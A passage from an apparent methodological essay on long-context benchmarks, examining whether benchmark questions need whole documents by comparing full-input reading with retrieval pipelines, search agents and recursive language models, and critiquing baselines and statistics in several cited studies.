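In a further experiment on 510 of the questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 63.1% with the full discussion and 66.7% when it also had the scope. With correct labels for the individual comments, such as whether each reply endorses a proposal, it scored 81.4%. With both the scope and the labels it scored 98.6%, so it could easily combine the labels once it had the right ones for the right comments.

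This result weakens the claim that the benchmark tests understanding of whole discussions. Much of the difficulty seems to lie in judging single comments, which a system could often do by reading each comment with the one it answers. Some labels may depend on more distant parts of the discussion, so the result doesn't prove that reading in pieces would work, but it gives a designer good reason to test that.

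### One chunk at a time

Testing every chunk separately is the most direct way to find local questions, but its results are also the easiest to misread. Suppose a designer splits a document into 20 chunks, asks a model the same four-option question with each chunk, and calls the question local if any of the 20 answers is correct. If no chunk helps and the model guesses independently each time, the chance of at least one correct answer is about 99.7% (1 − 0.75²⁰). The designer would therefore label nearly every question local, including those that need the whole document.

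A model that sees the same question and options 20 times will tend to pick the same option, so its guesses aren't independent and the true rate of lucky hits is probably lower. The designer can estimate it by repeating the test with 20 chunks from an unrelated document and counting how many questions are still classified as local.

It also helps to require the model to answer correctly from the same chunk under four random orders of the options. A guess by position then succeeds 1 time in 256, and the chance that at least one of 20 chunks passes by luck falls to about 7.5%. Longer documents need a stricter rule. A discussion of 73,000 tokens makes 143 chunks of 512 tokens, which raises the chance to 43%, but requiring six orders lowers it to about 3%. Reordering doesn't help if the model prefers an option for its wording, so the designer should also set aside questions that the model gets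 right without the document.

Alternatively, the system can choose one chunk's answer without seeing the correct answer, as Min and colleagues' single-paragraph model did. Because it gives only one answer per question, its chance of guessing correctly on a four-option test stays at 25%. But it will miss some local questions by picking the wrong chunk.

Questions about whether something is absent need separate treatment. Yu and colleagues report that 88% of PRELUDE's questions need evidence from several parts of the book. This figure is based on annotators' labels and counts all 795 questions except the 94 where a single detail contradicts the backstory. In 434 of the questions, the backstory is consistent with the novel. For these, a model that reads one chunk will usually find no contradiction in it and correctly answer "consistent". The test would then label the question local, although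 confirming the answer requires checking the rest of the book.

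## Experiments that replace the document with retrieved passages

Giving a model every chunk separately takes many calls and gives it many chances to guess the right answer. A test that needs fewer calls uses a retrieval pipeline to pick a few chunks, then checks whether the model does as well with those as with the whole document. The model and the questions stay the same, and the retrieved text is limited to a fixed length, such as 2,048 tokens. If the two scores are about equal, many of the questions are probably local.

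Results for individual questions are more useful than averages, which can hide a lot of disagreement. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Long Context vs. RAG for LLMs*, compared the two methods on 13,628 questions from 12 datasets, after removing questions that GPT-4o could answer without any text.

| | Retrieval right | Retrieval wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full input right | 5,389 | 2,287 |
| Full input wrong | 1,294 | 4,658 |

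Full-input reading answered 56.3% of the questions correctly, and retrieval answered 49.0%. The gap is only about seven points, but on 26% of the questions one method was right and the other wrong.

The 5,389 questions that both methods answered correctly are the best candidates for local questions. Some may not be local, because the retriever also searched a language model's summaries of groups of chunks, and a summary it retrieved could cover much of the document.

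The 2,287 questions that only full-input reading got right are harder to interpret, because retrieval may fail on a question that is still local. One asks for the debt-to-GDP ratio of the country in whose government Anthony Ukpo served. A sentence about Ukpo and another about Nigeria's economy are enough to answer it, but the pipeline missed the one about the economy. HotpotQA and MuSiQue supply 556 of the 2,287, and their questions need at most four paragraphs.

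### The "short-context solvable" claim

Qian, Liu and colleagues argued in *Are Long-LLMs A Necessity For Long-Context Tasks?* (2024) that most long-context tasks are "short-context solvable", meaning that a model can do them using only short pieces of the input. They supported this with a mathematical argument and a system called LC-Boost.

The mathematical argument uses mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let X be the document, Y the answer, and X̃ the part of the document that the answer depends on. A standard result, the data processing inequality, then gives

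I(X; X̃) ≥ I(X; Y)

X̃ carries at least as much information about the document as the answer does. Qian and colleagues infer that some part of the document is always at least as useful as the whole for answering the question.

That is true but trivial, because the whole document counts as a part of itself. The inequality requires X̃ to carry at least as much information as the answer, but it puts no upper limit on the size of X̃. In the ferry log, the number of monthly rises is between 0 and 11, so the answer carries at most 3.6 bits (log₂ 12), but a reader needs all twelve passenger figures to work it out. With a thousand months, the reader would need a thousand figures and the inequality would still hold.

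Qian and colleagues also argue that a system can go through the document chunk by chunk, replacing the earlier chunks with a running summary. They say this loses nothing if the chunks are independent of one another and the summary keeps everything relevant from the earlier ones. Those conditions exclude the hard cases, such as the mate's broken leg, which a short summary of the April page would probably leave out.

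LC-Boost works with at most 4,000 tokens at a time:

1. The model reads the question and chooses a strategy. It can retrieve the most relevant chunk, summarise every chunk, extract key sentences from every chunk, or read the chunks in order until it can answer.
2. It applies the strategy and keeps the text it extracts.
3. It answers from the text it has kept.

With GPT-3.5 as the model, LC-Boost averaged 47.8 on questions about single documents, compared with 39.8 for GPT-3.5 reading the input directly in a 16,000-token window. It scored 56.4 to GPT-3.5's 38.7 on questions about several documents, and 31.8 to 28.1 on summarisation. This comparison gives LC-Boost an advantage, because Qian and colleagues cut out the middle of any text that didn't fit the window, and the average NarrativeQA text in their test was too long for it. But in a pilot study with GPT-4, whose window held 128,000 tokens,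 LC-Boost did at least as well as reading the full input on every type of task.

These good results for LC-Boost don't show that the questions are local, because the system is free to read everything. One of the paper's examples asks how many papers at ACL 2023, a conference on language processing, have a single author. Answering it requires reading the whole list of papers, which is about 45,000 tokens long. LC-Boost went through the list chunk by chunk, collected the single-author papers and correctly counted eight. Claude 3 Haiku, with the whole list in its context window, answered "one".

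LC-Boost's token use is more informative than its scores. On NarrativeQA it used 34.1% as many tokens as reading the full input, so it could often answer from part of the text. On GovReport, where the task is to summarise a report, it used 112% as many. The GovReport result is evidence against the all-at-once claim but not against the whole-text claim. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that some more complicated tasks may require the full document at once.

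### One model with 2,048 retrieved tokens

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GSM-∞*, ran a stricter comparison. (The name is often written GSM-Infinite.) They tested Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, on four benchmarks: RULER, LongBench, LongBench v2 and LOFT. LongBench mostly reuses existing datasets, and LOFT mainly asks a model to find the right documents in a large collection. The model answered from the full text and from two retrieval pipelines:

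- **One-pass retrieval** ranks the chunks by similarity to the question and gives the model the top 2,048 tokens.
- **Interactive retrieval** lets the model write new queries as it answers, for up to ten rounds. In each round it sees only the latest 2,048 tokens and its own writing so far.

The interactive pipeline can therefore read up to 20,480 tokens in total, which is more than the whole of an 8,000-token document.

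| Task | Input length | Full input | One-pass | Interactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable tracking (RULER) | 8K | 100 | 82.4 | 98.4 |
| Variable tracking (RULER) | 64K | 100 | 78.4 | 98.8 |
| Most frequent words (RULER) | 64K | 95.3 | 88.7 | 72.0 |
| Common words (RULER) | 32K | 95.2 | 5.2 | 7.6 |
| Common words (RULER) | 64K | 6.2 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Passage counting (LongBench) | over 8K | 32.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 |
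| HotpotQA (LongBench) | over 8K | 76.4 | 63.1 | 55.9 |
| LongBench v2 | mixed | 30.0 | 25.0 | 33.0 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that retrieval generally performs about as well as reading the full input, and that these benchmarks are either too simple or padded with text that a retriever can filter out as irrelevant. The evidence is strongest for variable tracking, which means following a value through a chain of assignments. Interactive retrieval scored 98.8% on this task at 64K, even though ten rounds of retrieval cover less than a third of the text at that length.

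The result for the most frequent words is more surprising, because the question is about the entire text and one-pass retrieval scored 89% from about 3% of it. The most frequent words in the text are probably also the most frequent in the retrieved chunks, so the chunks serve as a sample. A designer who asks for a total or a ranking should check that a sample of the text isn't enough to answer correctly.

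Other results don't fit the claim of parity. At 64K, the length that the paper's main chart uses for RULER, all three methods scored close to zero on the common-words task. At 32K, where the model could still do the task, full-input reading led by about 90 points. Passage counting requires the model to recognise duplicates among many passages, and one-pass retrieval scored zero on it at every length. In the longest group of LongBench texts, one-pass retrieval was more than nine points behind on seven of the 13 tasks. It led by 53 to 12 on TREC, a question-classification task, but the score of 12 suggests that the model had trouble with the long prompt.

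The LongBench v2 scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing. The paper's percentages fit a sample of 100 questions, for which guessing has a standard deviation of 4.3 points, so guessing could plausibly have produced any of the three scores. The 38 questions on shorter texts are more informative. Llama scored 44.7% on them with the full text, 34.2% with interactive retrieval and 23.7% with one-pass retrieval. On the other 62 it scored 21.0% with the full text, which is no better than guessing. The overall scores look equal partly because they include longer texts that the model couldn't read.

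Bai and colleagues had a similar problem with their own retrieval baselines. Qwen2.5 scored 4.1 points higher with 32,000 retrieved tokens than with its full 128,000-token window, and GPT-4o's best retrieval score was only 0.6 points below its score without retrieval. Bai and colleagues take the experiments as confirmation that retrieval alone can't solve LongBench v2. Retrieval didn't solve it, but neither did reading the full input, so the comparison is poor evidence that the questions need more than retrieval. *InfoFlow KV* (2026) restricts its LongBench v2 test to 180 questions on shorter texts because heavy truncation often leaves the full-input baseline close to guessing.

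On LOFT, one-pass retrieval beat reading the full input on 10 of the 12 datasets, which is unsurprising because retrievers are designed to find documents.

### Distractors that resemble the evidence

To see why retrieval did so well on variable tracking, Zhou and colleagues ranked the chunks of one problem by their similarity to the question. The necessary chunks ranked near the top because the filler was unrelated to the question. RULER's filler consists of generic statements such as "The sky is blue", so adding more of it lengthens the document without making the evidence much harder to find.

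Their own benchmark uses distractors that are connected to the evidence. A program first draws a graph in which each node is a quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity is used to calculate another. It then turns the graph into a school arithmetic problem. One of the paper's examples asks for the total number of adult animals in Bundle Ranch, and two of its statements are enough:

- There are 3 adult eagles in Bundle Ranch.
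- There are twice as many adult owls as adult eagles in Bundle Ranch.

The answer is 3 + 6 = 9. The problem also states that Hamilton Farm has four times as many adult owls as Bundle Ranch. This doesn't affect the answer, but it mentions the right animal and the right ranch, so a retriever is likely to rank it as highly as the evidence. The program can add any number of such statements. The arrows always run from the original quantities to the new ones, so these distractors can't change the answer.

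In a test with 8,000-token inputs, Zhou and colleagues compared these distractors with generic filler and with irrelevant commentary written by GPT-4o. Retrieval did better than reading the full input when the added text was filler or commentary, but much worse when it was connected distractors. This is convincing evidence that the kind of distractor matters, and designers who want to lengthen a document should copy the method.

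It doesn't turn the problems into whole-document questions, though. The evidence is still a limited set of statements, even if similarity search can't identify them. In the example, a system could search for the exact phrase "adult owl in Bundle Ranch", find that the number depends on the eagles, and search for those next. An agent that chooses what to read could do this however many distractors there were. The distractors may also make the problems harder for an unintended reason. The program keeps the numbers in the evidence positive and below four digits but doesn't check those in the distractors, and Zhou and colleagues noticed that odd values sometimes confused the models.

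### When a question needs two passages or more

*LaRA* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) made the comparison on natural documents. It used novels, financial statements and sets of related academic papers, each close to 32,000 or 128,000 tokens long, and replaced the characters' names in the novels so that models could rely less on memory. Eleven models from 2024 answered 2,326 questions, either from the full text or from five retrieved chunks of 600 tokens each. The table shows the full text's lead over retrieval in percentage points, so a negative number means retrieval did better.

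| Task | 32K | 128K | 128K without Mistral-Nemo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a stated fact | 0.1 | −5.3 | −0.9 |
| Reasoning or calculating | 4.7 | −1.4 | 2.0 |
| Comparing parts of the text | 15.2 | 14.3 | 18.2 |
| Recognising that the text has no answer | −10.4 | −22.4 | −20.3 |
| Average of the four tasks | 2.4 | −3.7 | −0.2 |

Li, Zhang and colleagues report that reading the full input scores higher at 32K and retrieval scores higher at 128K. The reversal depends mostly on one model. At 128K, Mistral-Nemo scored 15.2% with the full text and 53.3% with retrieval, and the two methods are almost level when that model is excluded.

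Retrieval's large lead on unanswerable questions also needs careful interpretation. The correct response is that the text doesn't mention the matter, and a pipeline that finds nothing relevant tends to give that response anyway. On the other three tasks combined, full-input reading leads by 2.6 points at 128K, even with Mistral-Nemo included. A designer looking for local questions should leave the unanswerable ones out of the average.

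GPT-4o wrote each of the comparison questions from two segments of the text. They are mostly local questions on which retrieval fails, although they look like the best evidence that some questions need the whole document. Li, Zhang and colleagues found two main reasons for the failures. Some questions describe one side of the comparison in detail and barely mention the other, so the search finds only one of the passages. Others describe the comparison in abstract terms that match neither passage.

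Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, measured how often a search finds only part of the evidence. They used the 2,255 answerable questions from MultiHop-RAG, a benchmark built on 609 news articles. Each question has two to four marked facts. When the search returned ten chunks of 256 tokens, it found at least one marked fact for 82% of the questions but every marked fact for only 19%. *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (2026) likewise describes a single search as fragile when a question needs evidence from several sections.

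Probability explains much of that gap. If a search has an independent 50% chance of finding each fact, it will find at least one of three facts 87.5% of the time and all three 12.5% of the time. A designer can therefore make one-pass retrieval fail by requiring more facts per question, even though a handful of passages would still answer it.

Banerjee and colleagues treat the 19% as an upper limit on answers that rest on all the evidence, provided every marked fact is necessary. The share of correct answers can be higher. In a pilot of 50 questions, GPT-5 answered 29 correctly from four chunks, although the search had found all the marked facts for only seven, so at least 22 of its correct answers came without some of the marked evidence. Some of the marked facts may be unnecessary, as in HotpotQA, or GPT-5 may have remembered the news or guessed. Asking the questions without any articles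 would help separate these explanations.

GPT-5 scored 82% with the full input and 60% with ten retrieved chunks. Banerjee and colleagues point out that the two conditions weren't equally hard. The full input contained the articles with the evidence plus 20 others, while the retriever had to search all 609. With 200 chunks, the retriever found all the facts for 90% of the questions, and GPT-5 scored 78%. The remaining four-point gap is only two of the 50 questions, so incomplete retrieval seems to have been GPT-5's main problem.

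They made a fairer comparison with questions about scientific papers, giving both methods the same 11 papers. Each question identified its paper by an author's surname or a few words of the title. On the 38 questions with an answer, the five models they tested scored 0.05 to 0.13 higher with the full papers than with the best retrieval setting, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is probably because a paragraph deep inside a paper rarely names its author, so the search can't connect it with the question. Retrieval again fell short on questions that may need only one paragraph, and storing the author and title with every chunk might fix much of the problem.

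### Weak retrievers and weak readers

A low retrieval score can mean that the retriever is bad. Li, Cao and colleagues tried six retrievers with GPT-4o on the same set of questions. GPT-4o answered 20.4% of them correctly with BM25, a standard keyword method, and 38.5% with RAPTOR, which groups similar chunks and summarises them at several levels. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4 Turbo changed the scores by less than one point for each of three retrievers. A designer who had tried only BM25 would have overestimated how many questions retrieval can't solve.

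*Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (Laitenberger, Manning and Liu, 2025) compared several pipelines at the same token budgets. A simple pipeline that keeps the retrieved chunks in their original order did as well as the more elaborate RAPTOR, or better. Li, Cao and colleagues, however, found that RAPTOR did much better than the simple retrievers they tested. Differences in the amount and order of the retrieved text may partly explain the conflict. Before concluding that retrieval fails, a benchmark designer should at least try a pipeline that keeps the original order, with several token budgets.

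Equal scores can also mean that the model is bad at reading long inputs. In LaRA at 128K, GPT-4o scored 6.9 points higher with the full text than with retrieval, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 6.7 points lower. Both models had the same questions and retriever, so a designer who tested only Llama would have judged the questions to be much more local than one who tested only GPT-4o. *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* (2024) found that models did better with the full input than with retrieval, and suggested that an earlier study may have found the opposite because it used weaker models and shorter contexts.

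A weak model may answer incorrectly even when it is given the right passage. *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can answer a question correctly from one passage and then get it wrong when other retrieved passages are added. Retrieving more passages can therefore raise the chance of finding the evidence but lower the score. In LaRA, Qwen2.5 72B kept improving as the number of chunks grew, but the 7B version did best with an intermediate number.

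These comparisons would be easier to interpret with two more conditions, one that gives the model random chunks with the same token budget and one that gives it only the marked evidence. Suppose a model scores 50% both with the full document and with retrieval. If it also scores 48% with random chunks, the retriever contributes almost nothing, and the designer should look for clues in the questions or for answers that a random sample of the document can supply. If it scores 27% with random chunks and 90% with the evidence alone, both methods are missing or misusing most of the evidence, so their equal scores are a weak basis for judging the questions. But if it scores only 52% with the evidence alone, retrieval supplies nearly everything this model can use, and the designer needs a stronger model to find out whether the rest of the document matters.

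## Experiments with agents that search the document

A fixed retrieval pipeline searches once, using the wording of the question. An agent can use what it finds to decide what to search for next. For the question about Anthony Ukpo, an agent could learn that he served in Nigeria's government and then search for Nigeria's debt. Agents are a harder test for a benchmark because they can answer many local questions that a pipeline cannot.

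### How an agent reads selectively

Belcak and colleagues built an agent that searches a document stored as a text file outside the model's context window. At each step, the model writes one command, the computer runs it, and the result is added to the conversation. One command searches the file for a word or phrase and returns the matching lines with their line numbers. Another opens a passage, normally 6,000 characters and never more than 8,000 (about 2,000 tokens). The agent's instructions are to "read only what you need".

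In the strictest setting for long documents, the conversation can't exceed 16,000 tokens. When it reaches about 12,000, the agent has to stop and write a recap covering its progress, the evidence and where it was found, the failed searches and the next step. A new conversation then starts with the original question and the recap. The agent can still search the document for anything the recap left out. Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and most other popular coding agents use the same basic loop, according to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026).

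Belcak and colleagues print parts of several recorded runs. In one, the agent has to rank industries by consumer-related infringements over three decades, leaving out broadcasting. The source is four documents totaling about 404,000 characters, or roughly 100,000 tokens.

1. The agent searches for phrases such as "infringement notices" and for the word "Broadcasting". Two of the matches are eight lines apart in the same report.
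2. After some further checks, it opens lines 245 to 272 of that report, which has 657 lines. The passage gives 12 infringements for airlines, 4 for accommodation and 10 for a single broadcasting firm, all over 30 years.
3. In the same step, it searches the report for other sentences with similar wording, which could reveal more industries.

Twenty-eight lines contain at least two of the figures to rank and the one to leave out, although the question seems to require surveying all four documents.

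### Scores with a short live context

Belcak and colleagues compared agents that search the document with baselines that, according to the paper, had the full input in their context window. They used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents' live context was at most 16,000 tokens, except on Needle in a Haystack, where it was 48,000.

| Benchmark | Opus 4.5, baseline | Opus 4.5, agent | GPT-5.6 Sol, baseline | GPT-5.6 Sol, agent |
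|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2 | 68.0 | 67.6 | 70.8 | 72.6 |
| AA-LCR | 65.0 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |
| Loong | 70.1 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 82.7 |
| RULER | 62.5 | 95.7 | 65.5 | 96.4 |
| BABILong | 67.1 | 92.0 | 70.7 | 94.0 |
| Counting-Stars | 98.5 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.7 |
| Needle in a Haystack | 60.0 | 100.0 | 80.0 | 100.0 |

AA-LCR has 100 questions about sets of real documents, such as company reports and government consultations. Loong has 1,600 questions about sets of financial reports, legal cases or academic papers. BABILong hides short facts in the text of books, and the model has to combine them. Counting-Stars scatters 32 numbers through a text.

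The agents scored higher in 13 of the 14 comparisons. The exception was Opus on LongBench v2, where the difference was about two of the 503 questions. A larger live context helped a little on Loong, where GPT scored 84.6 with a limit of 48,000 tokens.

Opus read roughly the same amount regardless of document length in its runs on Loong and LongBench v2, where the documents range from about 8,000 words to 2 million.

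On AA-LCR, GPT scored 83% as an agent and 82% with the full input. As an agent, it processed about 11,000 new tokens per question, compared with 94,000 with the full input. The 11,000 include the instructions and the agent's own notes, so on average it opened at most 12% of the text. This is fairly convincing evidence that a model can answer most AA-LCR questions without reading most of the text.

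### What the baselines received

The agents' gains over the baselines are less convincing. Dividing the paper's token totals by the number of questions gives these averages:

| Benchmark and model | Baseline, new input | Baseline, output | Agent, new input | Agent, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2, Opus | 35,000 | 4,400 | 41,000 | 4,200 |
| LongBench v2, GPT | 18,000 | 2,400 | 19,000 | 3,200 |
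| AA-LCR, Opus | 104,000 | under 500 | 29,000 | 3,000 |
| AA-LCR, GPT | 94,000 | under 500 | 11,000 | 3,000 |
| Loong, Opus | 170,000 | 190 | 35,000 | 4,200 |
| Loong, GPT | 170,000 | 60 | 19,000 | 8,600 |
| BABILong, Opus | 131,000 | under 100 | 15,000 | 900 |
| BABILong, GPT | 126,000 | 550 | 4,200 | 550 |

The LongBench v2 baselines can't have read every document in full. The benchmark's 108 longest inputs have at least 170,000 tokens each, so together they exceed 18 million. The Opus baseline took in only 17.6 million new tokens across all 503 questions, and the GPT baseline took in 9.1 million.

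The Opus baseline also reused an average of 524,000 cached tokens, or text stored from earlier calls, per question. The model's window holds only 200,000 tokens, so the baseline must have made several calls per question. It was probably an agent too, searching the document and keeping its whole history. If so, the near-tie on LongBench v2 shows that an agent loses little by condensing its history into notes, but it doesn't test full-input reading.

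On other benchmarks, some inputs were too long for Opus. Every RULER input in the study had about 256,000 or 500,000 tokens, and BABILong's went up to a million. If BABILong's five lengths were equally common, its average input had nearly 400,000 tokens, about three times what either baseline received. The paper doesn't explain what happened to the rest of the text. Most of these inputs would have fit in GPT's 1,050,000-token window, but the GPT baseline seems to have received shortened inputs too.

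The large gains on RULER, BABILong and Needle in a Haystack may come mostly from baselines that never received the evidence. Zhang and colleagues report that frontier models now reliably find a single hidden fact in more than a million tokens, so needle baselines of 60% and 80% are suspiciously low.

On AA-LCR and Loong, the baselines' token counts are large enough to include whole documents, but the agents produced far more output than the baselines. GPT's output on Loong rose from about 60 tokens per question as a baseline to 8,600 as an agent. Models often do better when they write out their reasoning, so the extra output may explain part of Opus's 19-point gain on AA-LCR. It can't be the only factor, because GPT's output on AA-LCR also rose several-fold and its score rose by only one point.

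GPT's scores rose by 31 points on RULER and 23 on BABILong, although its output got shorter on RULER and stayed about the same length on BABILong. The shortened inputs could explain those gains, but more reasoning can't. A fairer experiment would give the full-input model enough room to reason at length, and would use only documents that fit in its window.

### Recursive language models

An agent that only searches and opens small windows will struggle with questions for which nearly every line matters. The recursive language models that Zhang and colleagues introduced can handle such questions because the main model's code can call other models on many pieces of the text.

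At the start, the main model sees only the question, the length of the document and perhaps its first few lines. Because the code can call a model, a short loop can send it hundreds of pieces of the document and store the answers in a list. The main model doesn't have to read the pieces or the whole list. At greater recursion depths, the called models can run the same process on their own pieces.

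The instructions for these systems tell the model to look through the entire text before answering, which is nearly the opposite of what Belcak and colleagues instructed.

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 as the main model and the smaller GPT-5-mini for further calls. They tested this combination on Oolong, where the model classifies a long list of questions and reports on the totals, and on OOLONG-Pairs, where it lists pairs of users.

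| System | Oolong (131,000 tokens) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with the full input | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, a coding agent, with GPT-5 and the text in a file | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive system without further calls | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive system, one level of calls | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive system, three levels | 58.0 | 76.0 |

The version without further calls can still run code on the text, but it has to classify the questions with crude rules, such as keyword matching. It scored lower on Oolong than reading the full input did, so the calls that read the text seem to matter there.

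One recorded run on OOLONG-Pairs shows how the system covers the whole text. The main model, here Qwen3-Coder, had to list every pair of users in which both had asked for a description or an abbreviation. It split 787 questions into batches of 100 and had another model classify each batch. Code then found 131 users who qualified and listed all 8,515 pairs (131 × 130 / 2), so no model call had to compare two users.

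The run still failed. The model kept redoing the work and finally wrote a new, incorrect answer instead of returning the list it had stored. An agent that has read everything it needs can therefore still give a wrong answer because it mismanages its own results.

The results also depend on the model. Qwen3-Coder scored 48.0 on Oolong with one level of calls and 32.0 with three, partly because its code often contained errors. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction with two other open models, reports that redundant calls greatly increased time and token use. *PEEK* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores between 23.0 and 46.5 on three parts of Oolong with GPT-5-mini as the main model.

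### Whether any task needs a long context

Belcak and colleagues write that they found no evidence of tasks that inherently need a long context, although they don't rule such tasks out.

They also call their result unsurprising, because Alan Turing's definition of computation already assumes a machine that reads a limited amount of input at a time. This is a good argument against the all-at-once claim, but it applies equally to tasks that need every page. Turing's machine can read its whole input one symbol at a time, and an agent with a 16,000-token window can likewise read a million-token document from beginning to end.

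The other reply is that the benchmarks contain few whole-document questions. Singhal and colleagues examined 12 established tasks of the kind researchers use to test long-context models and classified all of them as linear in corpus size. Agents opened little text on AA-LCR, which is consistent with this.

A comparison that uses the same model throughout supports this reply more directly. *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) tests Qwen3.8-27B with the full input, in a recursive system, and in Pi, an agent that searches a file and can hand work to other agents.

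| Benchmark | Full input | Pi | Recursive system |
|---|---|---|---|
| LooGLE v2 | 44.1 | 61.6 | 51.4 |
| CTC-Bench | 7.9 | 1.0 | 19.1 |
| OOLONG-Real | 20.7 | 16.8 | 33.3 |

Pi did best on LooGLE v2, a general long-document benchmark, and worst on the two benchmarks designed to require most of the text. Full-input reading was at a disadvantage on LooGLE v2, where the texts average about 675,000 tokens. But the results on the other two are what we would expect if selective search works mainly on questions that need little of the document. If Belcak and colleagues had included more tasks that require most of the text, their agents' results might have been much less impressive.

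The recursive system's lead on those two benchmarks is evidence against the all-at-once claim, although its scores are still low.

*LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen et al., 2026) shows that the choice of agent matters as well. In one of its tasks, the model receives 700 memos and must find the 15 that contradict what other memos establish together. For example, one memo says that Ms. Lee teaches Algebra 101, another says that she teaches it on Monday morning, and a third says that the class is on Friday afternoon. An answer is correct only if it lists exactly those 15 memos.

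GPT-5.6 Sol got 44% of these problems right with the full input, 100% with mini-swe-agent and 10% with OpenCode. A designer who had tried only OpenCode would have concluded that agents fail at the memo task. Mini-swe-agent cost $0.58 per problem and the full input cost $1.17, so a larger budget doesn't explain the agent's success. Belcak and colleagues adapted their own agent from mini-swe-agent.

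Agents sometimes did worse than full-input reading. In another task, the model gets about 120,000 tokens of documents on 160 people and must find the five who meet several conditions. Full-input reading scored 58% and mini-swe-agent 42%. When the task was to find programs that do the same thing among 200 candidates, full-input reading scored 44% and OpenCode scored 0%. These results are a reason to doubt that search can always replace full-input reading, but they don't establish a need for long context, since a better agent might succeed. Pham and colleagues also didn't limit the live context to 16,000 tokens, so the perfect memo score doesn't prove that a short context is enough.

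Some of the best evidence that notes lose information comes from Belcak and colleagues' own tests on FRAMES, whose questions combine facts from 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles. Two versions of the agent searched the same articles, but one kept its full history while the other condensed it into notes whenever it reached the limit. Condensing lowered the score in all eight comparisons, by 1.3 to 3.7 points. The loss is small, but this test isolates the effect of condensing better than the comparisons with full-input baselines because only the handling of the history changed.

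The experiments make it hard to defend the claim that a model must read the document all at once, at least for the benchmarks Belcak and colleagues tested. They don't settle whether the model must read the whole text. That has to be checked for each question, using a record of what the agent read.

### Reading logs as evidence

For each question, a designer who runs an agent on a benchmark should log the share of the document the agent opened, the number of searches it made and the number of tokens it wrote. The share is the total length of the passages that reached the main model or any model it called, counting overlapping text once, divided by the length of the document.

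A question isn't always local when an agent opens only a small share of the document. For example, an agent could count the months in which ferry traffic rose by searching the log for "passengers" and getting one line from each page. If those lines contain only the passenger figures, the agent has opened 2.5% of the log, but the answer depends on all twelve pages. The designer should therefore also record how many parts of the document the opened text comes from.

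Code complicates this further, because a script could extract the twelve figures, count the rises and return only the number 7. The model itself would read almost none of the document, and its conversation would be just as short if the document had five thousand pages. The finding that conversations don't grow with document length is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the questions are local, unless the run log also records what the scripts processed.

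Reading a large share of the document is ambiguous too, because an agent may read everything only because its instructions tell it to. The designer can run the agent once with instructions to read sparingly and once with instructions to read everything. If it does equally well both times, the extra reading was probably unnecessary. The designer can then give a fresh model only the text that the agent opened in the sparing run. If that model answers correctly, the question needs no more than that text.

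The number of searches is useful mainly for comparing questions about the same document. Gu and colleagues point out that agents often spend their first several steps working out what a document contains and how it is organised. A designer can estimate this overhead by asking an obviously local question about the same document and counting the searches. When Gu and colleagues gave a recursive system a short guide to the text, built up from its work on earlier questions, its score on one part of Oolong rose from 30.3 to 58.1. A low score may therefore mean only that the agent was unfamiliar with the document.

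Logging output tokens shows whether an agent could reason at greater length than the model given the full input. The designer should count the tokens written by every model the agent calls, and record how many calls it makes. In Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab's tests, the untrained Qwen3.8-27B made further calls in only 43% of its runs as a recursive system, so the other 57% involved no recursion.

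Coding researchers already study this kind of record. *ContextBench* (2026) evaluates how well coding agents retrieve the code they need, as well as whether they fix the problem. For long documents, logs of wrong answers may be the most informative. On Loong, GPT answered only 52% of the questions perfectly with a 16,000-token live context. If it stopped after opening a few passages on the other 48%, some of those questions may depend on the whole document, and an agent could answer them by reading further. If it opened all the marked evidence and still failed, more searching is unlikely to help.

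## Synthetic tasks built to defeat retrieval

An agent's reading log is easiest to interpret when the designer knows exactly which parts of the document matter. In a synthetic task, a program writes or assembles the text, so it can record where the evidence is and compute the answer without an annotator.

A designer can also vary one thing at a time. For example, the designer could put the same twelve monthly passenger figures in a generated ferry log of 5,000 tokens and one of 500,000, or move the May figure from the first page to the last. Any consistent change in the score would then come from the length in the first case and the position in the second.

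The drawback is that if a simple program can generate a task, another simple program can often solve it. For each task, a designer therefore has to check whether keyword search, embedding retrieval, a chunk-by-chunk tally, or a few lines of code can still solve it.

### Needle tests and RULER

Gregory Kamradt's needle test from 2023 hid a sentence about San Francisco in essays by Paul Graham. A common later version hides the sentence "One of the special magic numbers for long-context is: 12345" and asks for the special magic number for long-context. Graham's essays are unlikely to mention special magic numbers, so a word search finds the answer directly. The blogger nrehiew points out in *Evaluating Long Context (Reasoning) Ability* that the hidden sentence is also unrelated to the surrounding text, and that a model needs almost no reasoning to repeat it.

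*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to 13 tasks. Eight are needle tests, some with several needles to return or decoys with different labels. In the other five, the model must follow a value through a chain of variables, find the most common words in a list (two tasks), or answer questions from short-text datasets with unrelated paragraphs added (two tasks). All 17 models tested were advertised as handling at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half performed satisfactorily at that length.

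Frontier models have since largely solved RULER. In *Trained Agentic Context Management*, GPT-5.4 scored 95.4% with documents of both 10,000 and 320,000 tokens.

Much simpler methods also work on most of it. Repeated searches can follow the variables, as in Zhou and colleagues' test, and ordinary code can count the words. The counts must be complete, though. The system in the same paper, a small model that reads at most 8,000 tokens at a time, found every needle at every length, but its score on one of the common-words tasks fell from 100% to 18% as the documents grew. It passed on only part of the counts from each chunk, whereas complete counts would have added up exactly.

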